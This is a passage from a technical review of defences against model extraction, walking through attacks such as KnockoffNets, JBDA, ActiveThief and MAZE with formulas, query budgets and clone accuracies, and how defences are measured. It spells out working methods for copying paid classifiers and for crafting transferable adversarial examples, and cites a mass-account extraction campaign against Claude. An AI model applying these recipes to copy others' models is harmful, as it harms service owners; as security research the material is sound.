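# Defences against model extraction by attackers who hold partial or surrogate data

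## What does an attacker with some data do, and what can a defender change?

Model extraction, or model stealing, means training a copy of someone else's machine-learning model from its answers to queries. The attacker needs access only to the interface that ordinary customers use, not to the model's parameters, architecture or training data. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others sell predictions over the internet. Customers typically pay by the query (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*). With a copy, the attacker avoids these fees and, more importantly, the cost of collecting and labelling training data. The attacker can also use the copy to find inputs that fool the original (Kariyappa, Prakash and Qureshi, 2020, *MAZE*).

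Suppose a company sells access to a bird classifier. A customer uploads a photograph, pays a small fee and gets back a species. A rival wants the same product without the years of labelling, and has either a few hundred bird photographs or a large collection of general photographs, few of which show birds. With either collection, the rival's basic plan is to send the photographs to the company's service, record the answers, and train a model to reproduce them. The company's model is the *victim model* and the rival's copy is the *clone model*. The *query budget* is the number of photographs the rival can send before money or time runs out. Photographs of the kind the company trained on are *in-distribution data*, and other photographs, such as those of teapots, are *out-of-distribution data*.

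*Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019) reports a reasonable copy of an image-analysis service made for as little as $30. *Dynamic Neural Fortresses* (Luan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests a setup very close to the bird case. The victim model sorts photographs into the 200 species in the CUB200 dataset, and the attacker has 23,000 queries and takes pictures from Caltech256, a collection of everyday objects and animals.

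How much an attacker learns from each query depends on the form of the victim's answer. A *soft label* gives a probability for every class: house sparrow 0.81, tree sparrow 0.12, and so on through all 200 species. A *hard label* gives only the most probable class. The small probabilities carry a lot of information because they show which species the victim treats as similar, and a clone can learn this from a single picture. In Luan and colleagues' experiment, a clone of an undefended victim classified 55.49% of the test birds correctly after training on soft labels and 31.29% after training on hard ones. Soft labels do not always produce the better clone. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey with some experiments of its own, reports an attack on a classifier of medical tissue images, using queries very unlike the victim's training data, in which the clone reached 37.06%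 accuracy with soft labels and 40.15% with hard ones.

### The attacker's objective

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *MISLEADER*, write the attacker's goal as an expected loss. With $V$ for the victim and $C$ for the clone, it reads:

$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{F}} \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}\big[\mathcal{L}(C(x), V(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is one query, and $Q$ is the distribution from which the attacker draws queries, such as general photographs. $V(x)$ and $C(x)$ are the victim's and the clone's answers to $x$. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ increases as the two answers differ more. Common choices are cross-entropy and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which both compare probability distributions. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over queries, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of models the attacker can train. The attacker looks for the model in $\mathcal{F}$ with the smallest average loss.

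Nobody can compute that average exactly. An attacker with query budget $B$ collects the pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_B, y_B)$, where $y_i = V(x_i)$, and minimises a sum instead, which is how Luan and colleagues put it:

$$\min_{C \in \mathcal{F}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{B} \mathcal{L}(C(x_i), y_i)$$

Neither formula uses true labels. The rival doesn't need an ornithologist to label the data because the victim model does it, so the clone also learns the victim's mistakes.

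The average also runs over $Q$, the attacker's pictures, whereas the rival's future customers will send pictures of birds. Kariyappa and colleagues define the goal as high accuracy on inputs from $P$, the distribution of the victim's training data. An attacker without such inputs cannot optimise this accuracy directly. Cheng and colleagues count an extraction as successful if the clone closely mimics the victim on $Q$. A clone could meet that criterion and still perform poorly on birds, so accuracy on $P$ seems to better describe what a rival wants. The further $Q$ lies from $P$, the more the attack depends on the clone generalising from pictures of objects such as teapots to pictures of birds.

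### Three kinds of attacker

The attacker's data largely determines $Q$, and Kariyappa and colleagues sort attacks accordingly.

An attacker with *seed data* holds a small in-distribution sample, 100 examples in one experimental setting. That is too little to train a good classifier, so the standard attack in this case, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation (JBDA), creates extra queries by making small computed changes to those images.

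An attacker with a *surrogate dataset* holds real data from another source. KnockoffNets, the standard attack in this setting, uses those data as queries. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019) examines a version in which the attacker does not know the victim's architecture, its training data, the purpose of the service or the meaning of its output classes, so the bird classifier could be, to this attacker, just a function that turns pictures into 200 numbers.

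An attacker with no data trains a generator, a second network that synthesises queries from random noise. *DiMEx* (2026) describes research shifting towards this approach and away from the public datasets that early attacks relied on. However, generated queries are less efficient, so the attacker needs many more of them. Luan and colleagues allow 20 million queries to copy a classifier of small pictures with ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 200 million for one with a hundred (CIFAR-100), against 23,000 for the birds. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per query, the bird attack costs $23 and the largest of the others $200,000. The tasks differ, so the ratio is only rough. But *HoneypotNet* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also describes synthesis attacks as often needing an impractical number of queries, and it regards attackers who select from existing pictures as a substantial threat in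 practice.

*Data-based extraction* covers attacks that use seed data or a surrogate dataset, while *data-free extraction* covers attacks that use a generator. Papers draw this line in different places. Luan and colleagues at one point call an attack data-based if the attacker either knows the victim's training dataset or has a surrogate dataset, but elsewhere they define it by information about the training data alone. Read literally, the second definition would class an attacker with 23,000 pictures of everyday objects and no idea what the victim trained on as data-free, yet their experiments treat this attacker as data-based. Cheng and colleagues mention only an external surrogate dataset, from a distribution "potentially different" from the victim's. A seed set of birds fits that definition only as a limiting case.

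The confusion is general. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on attacks against image classifiers and ended up with four categories of attacker data: original data from the victim's own distribution, problem-domain data (the same subject from a different distribution), non-problem-domain data, and none. They found ambiguity at every border:

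- If half of a dataset trains the victim and the attacker queries with the other half, some would call the attacker's half original data. Others reserve the word for the exact training pictures.
- A general photograph collection may contain birds. Some researchers remove the overlap, while others report it and leave the birds in, which helps the attacker.
- A generator in a "data-free" attack may itself have learned from real photographs.

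Many attackers, in any of the four categories, start the clone from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of photographs, which can give the clone a considerable head start. Oliynyk and colleagues note that papers often omit whether the clone started that way. Clone accuracies from two papers may therefore differ for reasons unrelated to the queries or the defence.

### What the defender knows and can change

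The company knows its own model, usually its training data, and roughly what ordinary traffic looks like. It does not know which customer is the rival, what pictures the rival owns, or what architecture the clone will have. Wang and colleagues assume the company is in an even weaker position, where it cannot tell attack queries from honest ones and may also lack the training data because it received the model already trained.

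Many defences assume that attack queries are out-of-distribution. Luan and colleagues justify this on the grounds that the interface exposes only inputs and outputs and that owners keep their training data private. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defence, makes the same assumption. Cheng and colleagues object that large models now train on vast amounts of diverse public data, and that attackers may hold equally broad and relevant collections. Ullah and Khojasteh (2026), in *ADS-C*, drop the assumption and give their attacker unlabelled data from the victim's own distribution.

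The assumption that an attacker lacks suitable data looks weak for a bird classifier. Secrecy keeps the company's exact training pictures from a rival, but bird photographs are all over the internet, and the victim model supplies the missing species names. The assumption is safer for a classifier of pathology slides, because matching pictures are much harder to find. Oliynyk and colleagues suspect that an attacker with problem-domain data may be the most practical scenario for image classifiers, and they find it the least studied.

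Zhao and colleagues list several changes the company can make. It can alter its answers or reduce them, for instance to hard labels. It can log queries, require customers to identify themselves and limit how fast they send pictures. It can also retrain or replace the model behind the interface, although Ullah and Khojasteh rule this out for their defender, who must act when answering a query. The company cannot control what the rival does with the answers afterwards.

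Honest customers limit all of this. Luan and colleagues state the defender's aim as the lowest possible clone accuracy on in-distribution test data, while the victim keeps its own accuracy on the same data. With $D$ for the defended victim and $C_D$ for a clone that learned from its answers, the aim becomes:

$$\min_{D} \; \mathrm{Acc}_P(C_D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{Acc}_P(D) \approx \mathrm{Acc}_P(V)$$

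$\mathrm{Acc}_P$ is accuracy on inputs from $P$. Without the constraint the problem is trivial, because the defender could ruin any clone by answering at random. Ullah and Khojasteh propose a break-even rule for defences that relax the constraint. If honest users lose one percentage point of accuracy for every point the clone loses, the company would do just as well selling a less accurate model.

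They hold their own defence to a stricter standard, under which the most probable class must never change. The defence therefore doesn't affect a birdwatcher who reads only the top species, or a rival who discards the probabilities and trains on the top species alone. The rival's training set is the same as it would be without the defence, as Ullah and Khojasteh confirm in a test. To spoil a hard-label clone, the company has to give wrong top answers on at least some inputs. It can give many of them without harming honest customers only on pictures those customers rarely send, so the defence again depends on whether the rival's pictures look different from theirs.

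### Prevention, detection and proof of theft

*Prevention* makes the answers poor training material. The company may distort the returned probabilities, divide queries among several models, or train the victim model to respond unhelpfully to unfamiliar pictures.

*Detection* looks for suspicious queries or accounts. It hinders the clone only if the company then refuses to answer, gives wrong answers or closes the account. A rival can also spread queries over many accounts to avoid detection. Ullah and Khojasteh cite Anthropic's disclosure that an extraction campaign against its language model Claude used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges.

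*Proof of theft* comes after the copying. The owner gives the victim model a watermark, some unusual behaviour that a clone should inherit, and later tests a suspect product for it. *CREDIT* (2026) aims for certified verification of ownership. In *HoneypotNet*, the defender alters the victim model's last layer so that clones inherit a hidden trigger, yet a KnockoffNets clone of a bird classifier still reaches 60.04% accuracy, against 61.25% without the defence. Such evidence may deter a rival or help in a lawsuit. However, Luan and colleagues note that verification "cannot reduce clone model accuracy", and the owner can prove nothing if the rival never makes the clone public. Only prevention, or detection followed by a response, can make the clone less accurate, so the following sections cover those two.

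## How do the two standard attacks work, and how well do they do against an undefended model?

Judging a defence requires knowing how good a clone the attacker gets without it. Papers on defences usually measure this with KnockoffNets for attackers with a surrogate dataset and JBDA for attackers with seed data. Both attacks are old for this field (JBDA dates from 2016 and KnockoffNets from 2019), but researchers still use them. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses KnockoffNets as one of its two extraction attacks.

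### KnockoffNets

The attacker first needs a large pool of pictures. Orekondy and colleagues used two public pools and didn't pick either to suit a particular victim. One was ILSVRC, which holds 1.2 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 categories. The other was a set of 550,000 photographs from OpenImages, a collection gathered from Flickr.

The attacker then draws pictures from the pool (at random, in the simplest version), sends them to the victim until the query budget runs out, and stores every answer. The bird classifier returns 200 probabilities even for a picture of a teapot. These don't identify the object, but the attacker can still use them as training data.

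Finally the attacker trains the clone on the stored pairs. Orekondy and colleagues start from a network already trained on ImageNet and minimise the cross-entropy between the two answers:

$$\mathcal{L}(y, \hat{y}) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} y_k \log \hat{y}_k$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $y_k$ is the victim's probability for class $k$, and $\hat{y}_k$ is the clone's. For a given picture, the loss is smallest when the clone returns exactly the victim's probabilities. The loss equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two answers plus the entropy of the victim's answer. The clone can't affect that entropy, so minimising the cross-entropy is equivalent to minimising the divergence.

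Orekondy and colleagues tried this on four victim models, one each for classifying pictures into 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. In the main experiment, victims and clones both used the ResNet-34 architecture. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the victim's test set. The clones in the last two columns learned from 60,000 random queries.

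| Victim's task | Victim | Clone, queried with the victim's own training pictures | Clone, ILSVRC | Clone, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8 | 82.6 | 75.4 | 73.6 |
| 200 bird species | 76.5 | 70.3 | 68.0 | 65.6 |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9 | 74.4 | 66.5 | 69.9 |
| 5 grades of eye disease | 58.1 | 54.3 | 47.7 | 47.0 |

With random pictures from a public pool, the clones reached 0.81 to 0.96 times the victim's accuracy. The choice of pool changed this ratio by at most 0.04, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large and diverse set of images will work.

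The birds are the most informative case. Only about 1% of the 200 species have a matching category in ILSVRC, yet the clone came within 2.3 percentage points of one trained using the victim's own roughly 6,000 training pictures. Very roughly, it took ten answers about general photographs to match one answer about a bird the victim had trained on. The two later clones of undefended bird classifiers described above, which reached 55% and 61%, look compatible with this.

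The image pool was more relevant to the bird classifier than the overlap in category names suggests. When Orekondy and colleagues let the attack choose which categories to sample, it drew mostly birds and other animals for the bird classifier, so ILSVRC clearly contained plenty of birds, though of other species. This is one of a few reasons not to conclude from the table that unrelated images, such as teapots, are enough to steal a bird classifier.

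No categories overlap for the eye-disease victim. Its clone scored 47.7% against the victim's 58.1%, a ratio of 0.82. That ratio overstates how much the clone recovered, because guessing would score 20% on a test set with 200 pictures for each of five grades. Above that baseline, the clone recovered 27.7 of the victim's 38.1 points, or 0.73.

The third, and probably the most important, is that victim and clone were both pre-trained on ImageNet here. The clone may mostly have had to learn how the victim combines familiar visual features into classes. According to a survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), the experiments in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* support this, since KnockoffNets coped with a difference in architecture as long as both models were pre-trained. Pre-training isn't always necessary, though, at least for small images.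 Kariyappa and colleagues started their clones from random weights, and their KnockoffNets clone of a CIFAR-10 classifier still reached 0.89 of the victim's accuracy.

The attacker does not need to guess the victim's architecture. In Orekondy and colleagues' tests, a ResNet-34 clone of a VGG-16 victim did about as well as a VGG-16 clone of a ResNet-34 victim. Larger clones did better, and AlexNet, a small, old model, did worst.

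Coarser answers weaken the attack less than a defender might hope. For the 256 kinds of object, a clone trained on only the top class reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of a clone trained on full soft labels. The ratio was 0.91 with the top two probabilities, 0.96 with the top five, and 0.99 with every probability rounded to two decimals.

In the $30 attack on a commercial service, Orekondy and colleagues had to query with face pictures, because the service described facial characteristics and returned nothing for pictures without a face. They drew these from two collections of 220,000 and 98,000 pictures, and they also knew what the output classes meant. Because they had data from the right problem domain, the result is weaker evidence that attacks work with unrelated data. The clones reached 0.76 to 0.82 of the service's performance on test sets of about 5,000 pictures, which were labelled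 by the service itself with manual screening. Such services charged $1 to $2 per thousand queries at the time, so $30 would have bought 15,000 to 30,000 queries.

### Is it worth choosing the queries?

Random selection can waste many queries on irrelevant images, such as pictures of dogs. Orekondy and colleagues therefore also tested an adaptive version, in which the attacker uses the victim model's earlier outputs to help choose what to send next.

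The adaptive attacker needs category labels for the surrogate pictures, arranged in a tree from coarse to fine. These labels need not have anything to do with the victim's classes. Each node $z$ of the tree has a score $H(z)$. The attacker walks down from the root and at each level picks a node with probability

$$\pi_t(z) = \frac{e^{H_t(z)}}{\sum_{z'} e^{H_t(z')}}$$

where the sum runs over the alternatives at that level and $t$ counts the steps of the attack. At the bottom of the tree the attacker sends the victim some pictures from the category $z_t$, computes a reward $r_t$ from the answers, and adjusts the score:

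$$H_{t+1}(z_t) = H_t(z_t) + \alpha\,(r_t - \bar{r}_t)\,(1 - \pi_t(z_t))$$

Here $\bar{r}_t$ is the average of recent rewards, and $\alpha$ is a step size that shrinks as the attacker returns to the same category. Categories with above-average rewards become more likely to be chosen.

Orekondy and colleagues tried three rewards, separately and in combination:

- *Certainty* is the gap between the victim's highest and second-highest probability. A large gap suggests that the picture resembles the victim's training data.
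- *Diversity* is high when the answer favours classes that have been rare in recent answers, which stops the attacker from milking a single category.
- *Loss* is high when the clone still disagrees with the victim about the picture.

How much the adaptive attack gains over random selection depends on what the pool contains. When Orekondy and colleagues hid the victims' training pictures in a pool of 2.2 million, the adaptive attack on the bird victim needed 10,000 queries to reach the 68.3% accuracy that random selection reached with 60,000. Ordinary surrogate datasets contained far fewer relevant pictures. With these, at 60,000 queries, the adaptive attack raised the bird clone's accuracy from 68.0% to 69.7% with ILSVRC and from 65.6% to 70.1% with OpenImages. Orekondy and colleagues write that the adaptive attack improved accuracy consistently across victims, but in their own figures the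 eye-disease clone fell from 47.7% to 44.6% with ILSVRC. They note elsewhere that the eye-disease victim answers confidently whatever the picture, so its confidence is a poor guide to which pictures are relevant.

Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *ACTIVETHIEF*, removed the need for category labels by using the clone to choose. The attacker sends a small random batch, trains a first clone on the answers, and then runs this clone on all the pictures not yet sent. That costs nothing, because the attacker owns the clone. In *uncertainty sampling*, the attacker next sends the pictures with the highest entropy:

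$$H(x) = -\sum_{j} \hat{y}_j \log \hat{y}_j$$

The attacker queries the target model on the inputs about which the current clone is least sure, as measured by the entropy of its predictions, then retrains the clone from scratch on all the answers collected so far, and repeats. For two classes, the entropy is 0.69 when the clone is split 50–50 and 0.06 when it is 99% sure.

Entropy here measures the clone's uncertainty, while Orekondy and colleagues' certainty reward measures the victim's certainty, so the two aren't opposites. A clear photograph of a species that the clone hasn't yet learned would score well on both. Orekondy and colleagues also tried rewarding the victim's uncertainty, but this worked badly because it favoured irrelevant pictures.

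Pal and colleagues tested uncertainty sampling and three alternatives. K-center picks pictures whose predicted probabilities lie far from those of the pictures already sent. DFAL picks pictures that the clone would reclassify after the smallest change, and the third alternative combines K-center and DFAL. The victims classified handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) and 43 kinds of traffic sign (GTSRB). The surrogate dataset was 120,000 shrunken ImageNet photographs, the clone had the victim's architecture, and the victim returned only hard labels. The figures show fidelity, the percentage of test inputs on which clone and victim agree.

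| Victim | Queries | Random | Uncertainty sampling | Best of the four strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10,000 | 91.64 | 94.64 | 95.80 |
| MNIST | 30,000 | 97.36 | 97.38 | 98.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 63.75 | 63.36 | 64.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30,000 | 76.82 | 76.75 | 78.36 |
| GTSRB | 10,000 | 67.72 | 67.30 | 72.71 |
| GTSRB | 30,000 | 83.84 | 85.49 | 86.71 |

Uncertainty sampling wasn't much better than random selection, and did worse in 6 of 15 comparisons across five budgets and three image victims. K-center and the combined strategy were more reliable, but their advantage was usually a few points. It is hard to know how much of that is noise, because fidelity sometimes fell as the budget grew. This was most visible for a classifier of film reviews, where random selection went from 78.79% at 15,000 queries to 74.70% at 20,000 and back to 80.71% at 25,000.

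The attacker gains much more from extra queries or soft labels than from a better way of selecting queries. Going from 10,000 to 30,000 random queries added 13 points on CIFAR-10. With 10,000 queries, soft labels raised the best strategy from 64.20% to 77.29% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.71% to 86.90% on traffic signs. For all three image victims, 10,000 soft labels worked about as well as 30,000 hard ones. So testing a defence only against random selection probably doesn't overlook a drastically stronger attacker, but testing it only with a small query budget might.

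Pal and colleagues also attacked three text classifiers with sentences from Wikipedia. With 30,000 queries, the copies made using the best strategies matched the victims' predictions on 83% to 87% of test inputs. Two of the victims had only two classes, which makes high agreement easier to reach, but the results show that the attack is not limited to images.

### JBDA

An attacker with seed data has the right kind of picture and too few of them. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, considered an attacker who can collect perhaps ten examples of each class and who gets back only hard labels. They first tried filling the gap with random noise, and the resulting clones failed to learn. Their solution was to let the current clone suggest where to look. The attack goes round a loop:

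1. Send the current set of inputs to the victim and record the labels.
2. Train the clone on the labelled set.
3. Use the clone to compute one altered copy of every input.
4. Add the copies to the set and start again.

The altered copy of an input $x$ is

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}(J), \qquad J = \frac{\partial C_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

where $c$ is the class that the victim assigned to $x$, and $C_c(x)$ is the clone's output for that class. $J$ is a row of the clone's Jacobian matrix, which gives the attack its name. It has one entry per pixel, and each entry measures how much the clone's output for class $c$ would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so each pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\lambda$ (or stays put if its entry is zero). Papernot and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.1$ for pixels on a scale from 0 to 1.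 The attacker can compute all of this alone, because it involves only the clone, and needs the victim again only to label the result.

The clone's output changes quickly in this direction, so the label of a point there should reveal more about the victim's behaviour than the label of a point in a random direction.

The set doubles in each round because the attacker keeps every old input and adds one new input for each. Starting with $n$ seeds, the attacker has $n \cdot 2^{\rho}$ inputs after $\rho$ rounds. With 150 seeds and six rounds, that is $150 \times 64 = 9{,}600$, which is also the total number of queries if the attacker stores the old labels.

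By the same arithmetic, only the 150 seeds among the 9,600 inputs are real pictures. Another 900 are one step away from their seed, 2,250 are two steps away, and the remaining 6,300 are three to six steps away. A pixel that moves in the same direction three times has shifted by 0.3, nearly a third of the range from black to white. Papernot and colleagues found that after a few rounds the computed inputs left the range of valid pixel values and had to be clipped. They got better clones by reversing the sign of $\lambda$ every few rounds. Clipping and reversal keep the pixel values valid, but they don't make the pictures look like something an honest customer would send.

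Doubling also makes the number of queries grow quickly. Papernot and colleagues suggest doubling only for the first $\sigma$ rounds and then altering just $\kappa$ randomly chosen inputs per round, which reduces the total to $n \cdot 2^{\sigma} + \kappa(\rho - \sigma)$. They report that this change does not reduce the clone's accuracy much. With invented settings of 150 seeds, $\sigma = 3$ and $\kappa = 400$, six rounds would need 2,400 queries instead of 9,600. Juuti and colleagues later published a randomised variant of the attack, known as JBRAND.

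#### What JBDA was for

Papernot and colleagues wanted to produce *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. Someone who has the model's parameters can compute these changes directly. Someone who doesn't can compute them on a clone and hope that the examples *transfer*, meaning that they also fool the victim. For the examples to transfer, the clone's boundaries between classes must be similar to the victim's, but the clone doesn't have to be accurate. Papernot and colleagues say they did not design JBDA to maximise accuracy.

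Their main experiment shows the difference. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST digits to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers automatically, and attacked the resulting classifier, which was 94.97% accurate. The clone's accuracy rose over six rounds as follows.

| Rounds of augmentation | 150 seeds from the MNIST test set | 100 digits drawn by hand on a trackpad |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.86% | 18.70% |
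| 2 | 65.38% | 29.79% |
| 4 | 80.36% | 40.64% |
| 6 | 81.20% | 67.00% |

Even clones that classified digits poorly produced adversarial examples that often fooled MetaMind's model. The success rate was 84.24% for examples computed on the clone with 81.20% accuracy and 78.72% for those computed on the clone with 67.00% accuracy. The link between accuracy and transfer was even weaker for traffic signs. A clone from 500 seeds reached 60.12% accuracy and two clones from 1,000 seeds reached 71.42%, but examples from the less accurate clone transferred about as well or better.

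It isn't clear how much of the rise in the table comes from the altered inputs. In each round, Papernot and colleagues retrained the clone from scratch with ten passes over the data. Ten passes over 150 pictures is very little training, and each doubling of the set also doubles the number of training steps. Training for longer on the 150 seeds alone might have produced part of the same improvement, but the experiment didn't test this.

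Defence papers nevertheless use JBDA to represent an attacker with in-distribution data who wants an accurate copy. *D-ADD* attributes the low accuracy of JBDA's clones to the attack's original purpose, which was to produce adversarial examples, and *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) describes the attack as successful only on small datasets. JBDA may not even be the best attack for producing adversarial examples. When Pal and colleagues compared the two attacks, 40.28% of the adversarial examples from JBDA's clone fooled an MNIST victim, against 59.55% of those from the best clone trained on ImageNet photographs. For traffic signs, the figures were 84.83% and 93.83%.

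### How much depends on the attacker's data?

Kariyappa and colleagues ran KnockoffNets, JBDA and an attack that sends pure noise against four undefended victims that return soft labels. The victims classify clothing (FashionMNIST), house numbers (SVHN), traffic signs and the ten classes of CIFAR-10. KnockoffNets sent the whole training set of one surrogate dataset. JBDA started with 100 seed examples and ran for six rounds. The numbers are clone accuracy divided by victim accuracy.

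| Victim (accuracy) | Surrogate dataset | KnockoffNets | JBDA | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST (91.04%) | MNIST | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| SVHN (95.25%) | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GTSRB (97.43%) | CIFAR-10 | 0.92 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| CIFAR-10 (92.26%) | CIFAR-100 | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.11 |

(At one point in their text, Kariyappa and colleagues give 0.41 for MNIST queries against FashionMNIST. In their results that figure belongs to noise, and everywhere else they report 0.52.)

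They think KnockoffNets depends on how similar the surrogate dataset is to the victim's data. The attack fails between handwritten digits and clothing because the images look nothing alike, and succeeds between CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 because both contain small photographs of subjects such as animals and vehicles. Similarity is probably part of the explanation, but it doesn't fit the middle rows of the table well. CIFAR-10 produced the table's two best clones even though it contains no house numbers or traffic signs.

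Diversity seems to explain the pattern better than subject matter does. MNIST contains 60,000 near-identical images of white strokes on black, while CIFAR-10 contains 50,000 colour photographs with varied shapes, textures and backgrounds. The KnockoffNets experiments also support this explanation, since two large, varied pools did almost equally well against every victim. Pal and colleagues likewise report that CIFAR-10 was consistently worse as a surrogate dataset than the more diverse ImageNet photographs, although they give no figures.

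These experiments can't settle the matter because Kariyappa and colleagues used a different victim in each row and only one surrogate dataset per victim. Some victims are easier to copy than others. SVHN is the clearest example. Pure noise already gives 0.82, so CIFAR-10 accounts for much less than the full 0.97. For traffic signs, noise gives only 0.19, so nearly all of the attack's success there must come from the photographs.

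The diversity explanation is more worrying for a defender, because an attacker can easily find a large and varied collection of pictures, even though pictures that resemble a company's private data may be hard to find.

KnockoffNets also needs relatively few queries to get these results. Kariyappa and colleagues' own data-free attack, MAZE, reached 0.91 to 0.99 but used up to 30 million queries. On traffic signs it reached 0.91, slightly less than KnockoffNets reached with 50,000 queries. MAZE did far better than KnockoffNets only on FashionMNIST (0.91 against 0.52), where the surrogate dataset was poor.

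#### Is JBDA really that weak?

JBDA did worse than pure noise against two of the four victims. Kariyappa and colleagues put this down partly to its queries, which stay closely tied to the 100 seeds. There are several problems with concluding from these results that an attacker with seed data is hardly worth defending against.

The comparison was unequal because JBDA's 100 seeds and six rounds make 6,400 queries, about an eighth of what KnockoffNets could use. Extra rounds would not have closed the gap, since Kariyappa and colleagues saw no further improvement after the sixth and report that Juuti and colleagues had observed the same. Extra seeds might well have closed it. With 100 seeds, or two to three pictures for each of 43 traffic signs, the clone reached an accuracy of 12.80%. Papernot and colleagues used 1,000 seeds for the same 43 signs and reached 71.42%, even though they had only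 hard labels. The clones and the training also differed, so the seeds don't explain all of the difference, but the 0.13 seems to reflect the small number of seeds more than JBDA itself.

The two groups also did not run quite the same attack. Kariyappa and colleagues write the update with the gradient of the clone's *loss* in place of the gradient of its output:

$$x' = x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(C(x), y)\big)$$

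If $y$ is a single class $c$ and $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, then $\mathcal{L} = -\log C_c(x)$, and its gradient has the opposite sign to $J$. Papernot and colleagues' formula therefore moves an input in the direction that raises the clone's probability for $c$, while Kariyappa and colleagues' formula moves it away from the class and towards the boundary. With soft labels, the two directions are no longer exact opposites. It's unclear how much this matters in practice, and Papernot and colleagues' trick of reversing $\lambda$ uses both directions anyway.

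The strongest evidence that JBDA understates the threat comes from MAZE-PD, an attack that uses the same data. Kariyappa and colleagues created it by extending MAZE to an attacker who holds 100 examples from the victim's training set. MAZE-PD trains a generator to produce queries that look like those examples, instead of altering them in small steps as JBDA does, and its clones reached 0.97 to 1.0 of the victim's accuracy. It needed between 2 and 24 times fewer queries than MAZE, which would still mean over a million at MAZE's default budget.

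JBDA is therefore an easy test of a defence. Its queries are few, artificial and concentrated around a handful of seeds, and it often produces a poor clone even when the model is undefended. It also doesn't show how a defence would perform against an attacker with thousands of real in-distribution pictures, who would have no reason to use JBDA.

The name KnockoffNets is also used for attacks with different kinds of data. In Orekondy and colleagues' main experiments, the attacker queried the victim with general photographs. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* splits each dataset into 60% for training the victim, 20% for the attack and 20% for testing, so its KnockoffNets attacker queries with data from the victim's own distribution.

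## How is a defence's success measured?

A rival who copies a bird classifier wants the copy to name birds correctly. Most papers therefore judge a defence by *clone accuracy*, the share of the victim's test set that the clone gets right. Suppose the test set has $N$ photographs $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of species $s_1, \dots, s_N$. Write $c(x)$, $v(x)$ and $d(x)$ for the top class according to the clone, the undefended victim and the defended victim. Then

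$$\mathrm{Acc}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(x_i) = s_i], \qquad \mathrm{Fid}(C) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[c(x_i) = v(x_i)]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if not. The second quantity is *fidelity*, the agreement between clone and victim. *Normalised clone accuracy* is $\mathrm{Acc}(C)/\mathrm{Acc}(V)$. The simplest measure of *utility* is $\mathrm{Acc}(D)$, the defended victim's accuracy, with $d$ in place of $c$ in the first formula.

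Dividing the clone's accuracy by the victim's helps when victims differ in accuracy, but the divisor should be the undefended victim's accuracy, because a rival using the clone competes with a company that still owns the original model. Suppose a defence lowers the victim's accuracy from 80% to 70% and the clone reaches 56%. The clone then has 0.70 of the original model's accuracy and 0.80 of the defended model's.

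### Accuracy or fidelity?

Here is an invented test set of ten photographs, with two clones.

| Photographs | Victim | Clone A | Clone B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | right | right | right |
| 6–7 | right | right | wrong |
| 8 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 9–10 | wrong | wrong, same answers as the victim | right |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| Fidelity | – | 90% | 50% |

Both clones have a normalised accuracy of 0.875. They are equally good for a rival who wants to sell a bird app, and accuracy is the right measure for that purpose. Fidelity matters more to someone who wants to study or attack the victim, and clone A is more useful to them because it makes the same mistakes as the victim on photographs 9 and 10. Fidelity can also indicate where a clone's knowledge came from. Clone B is right where the victim is wrong, which suggests but doesn't prove that it learned partly from other labels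 or from pre-training.

When an attacker wants adversarial examples, the most direct measure of a defence is how often those examples transfer to the victim model. This rate depends heavily on how much the attacker may change each image. Oliynyk and colleagues found maximum changes from 0.01 to 0.90 across 12 papers, so the papers' success rates aren't comparable.

### The perturbation budget

Accuracy misses part of what a defence costs honest customers, since some of them use the probabilities as well as the top class. Papers on output perturbation usually limit the change to each answer. If $y$ is the original answer and $y'$ the returned one, the limit is

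$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} |y'_k - y_k| \le \varepsilon$$

and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. With three species, suppose the victim's answer is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1).

- Changing it to (0.45, 0.2, 0.35) costs 0.25 + 0 + 0.25 = 0.5. The first species is still on top.
- Changing it to (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) costs 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1.0. The second species is now on top, so the customer gets a different bird.

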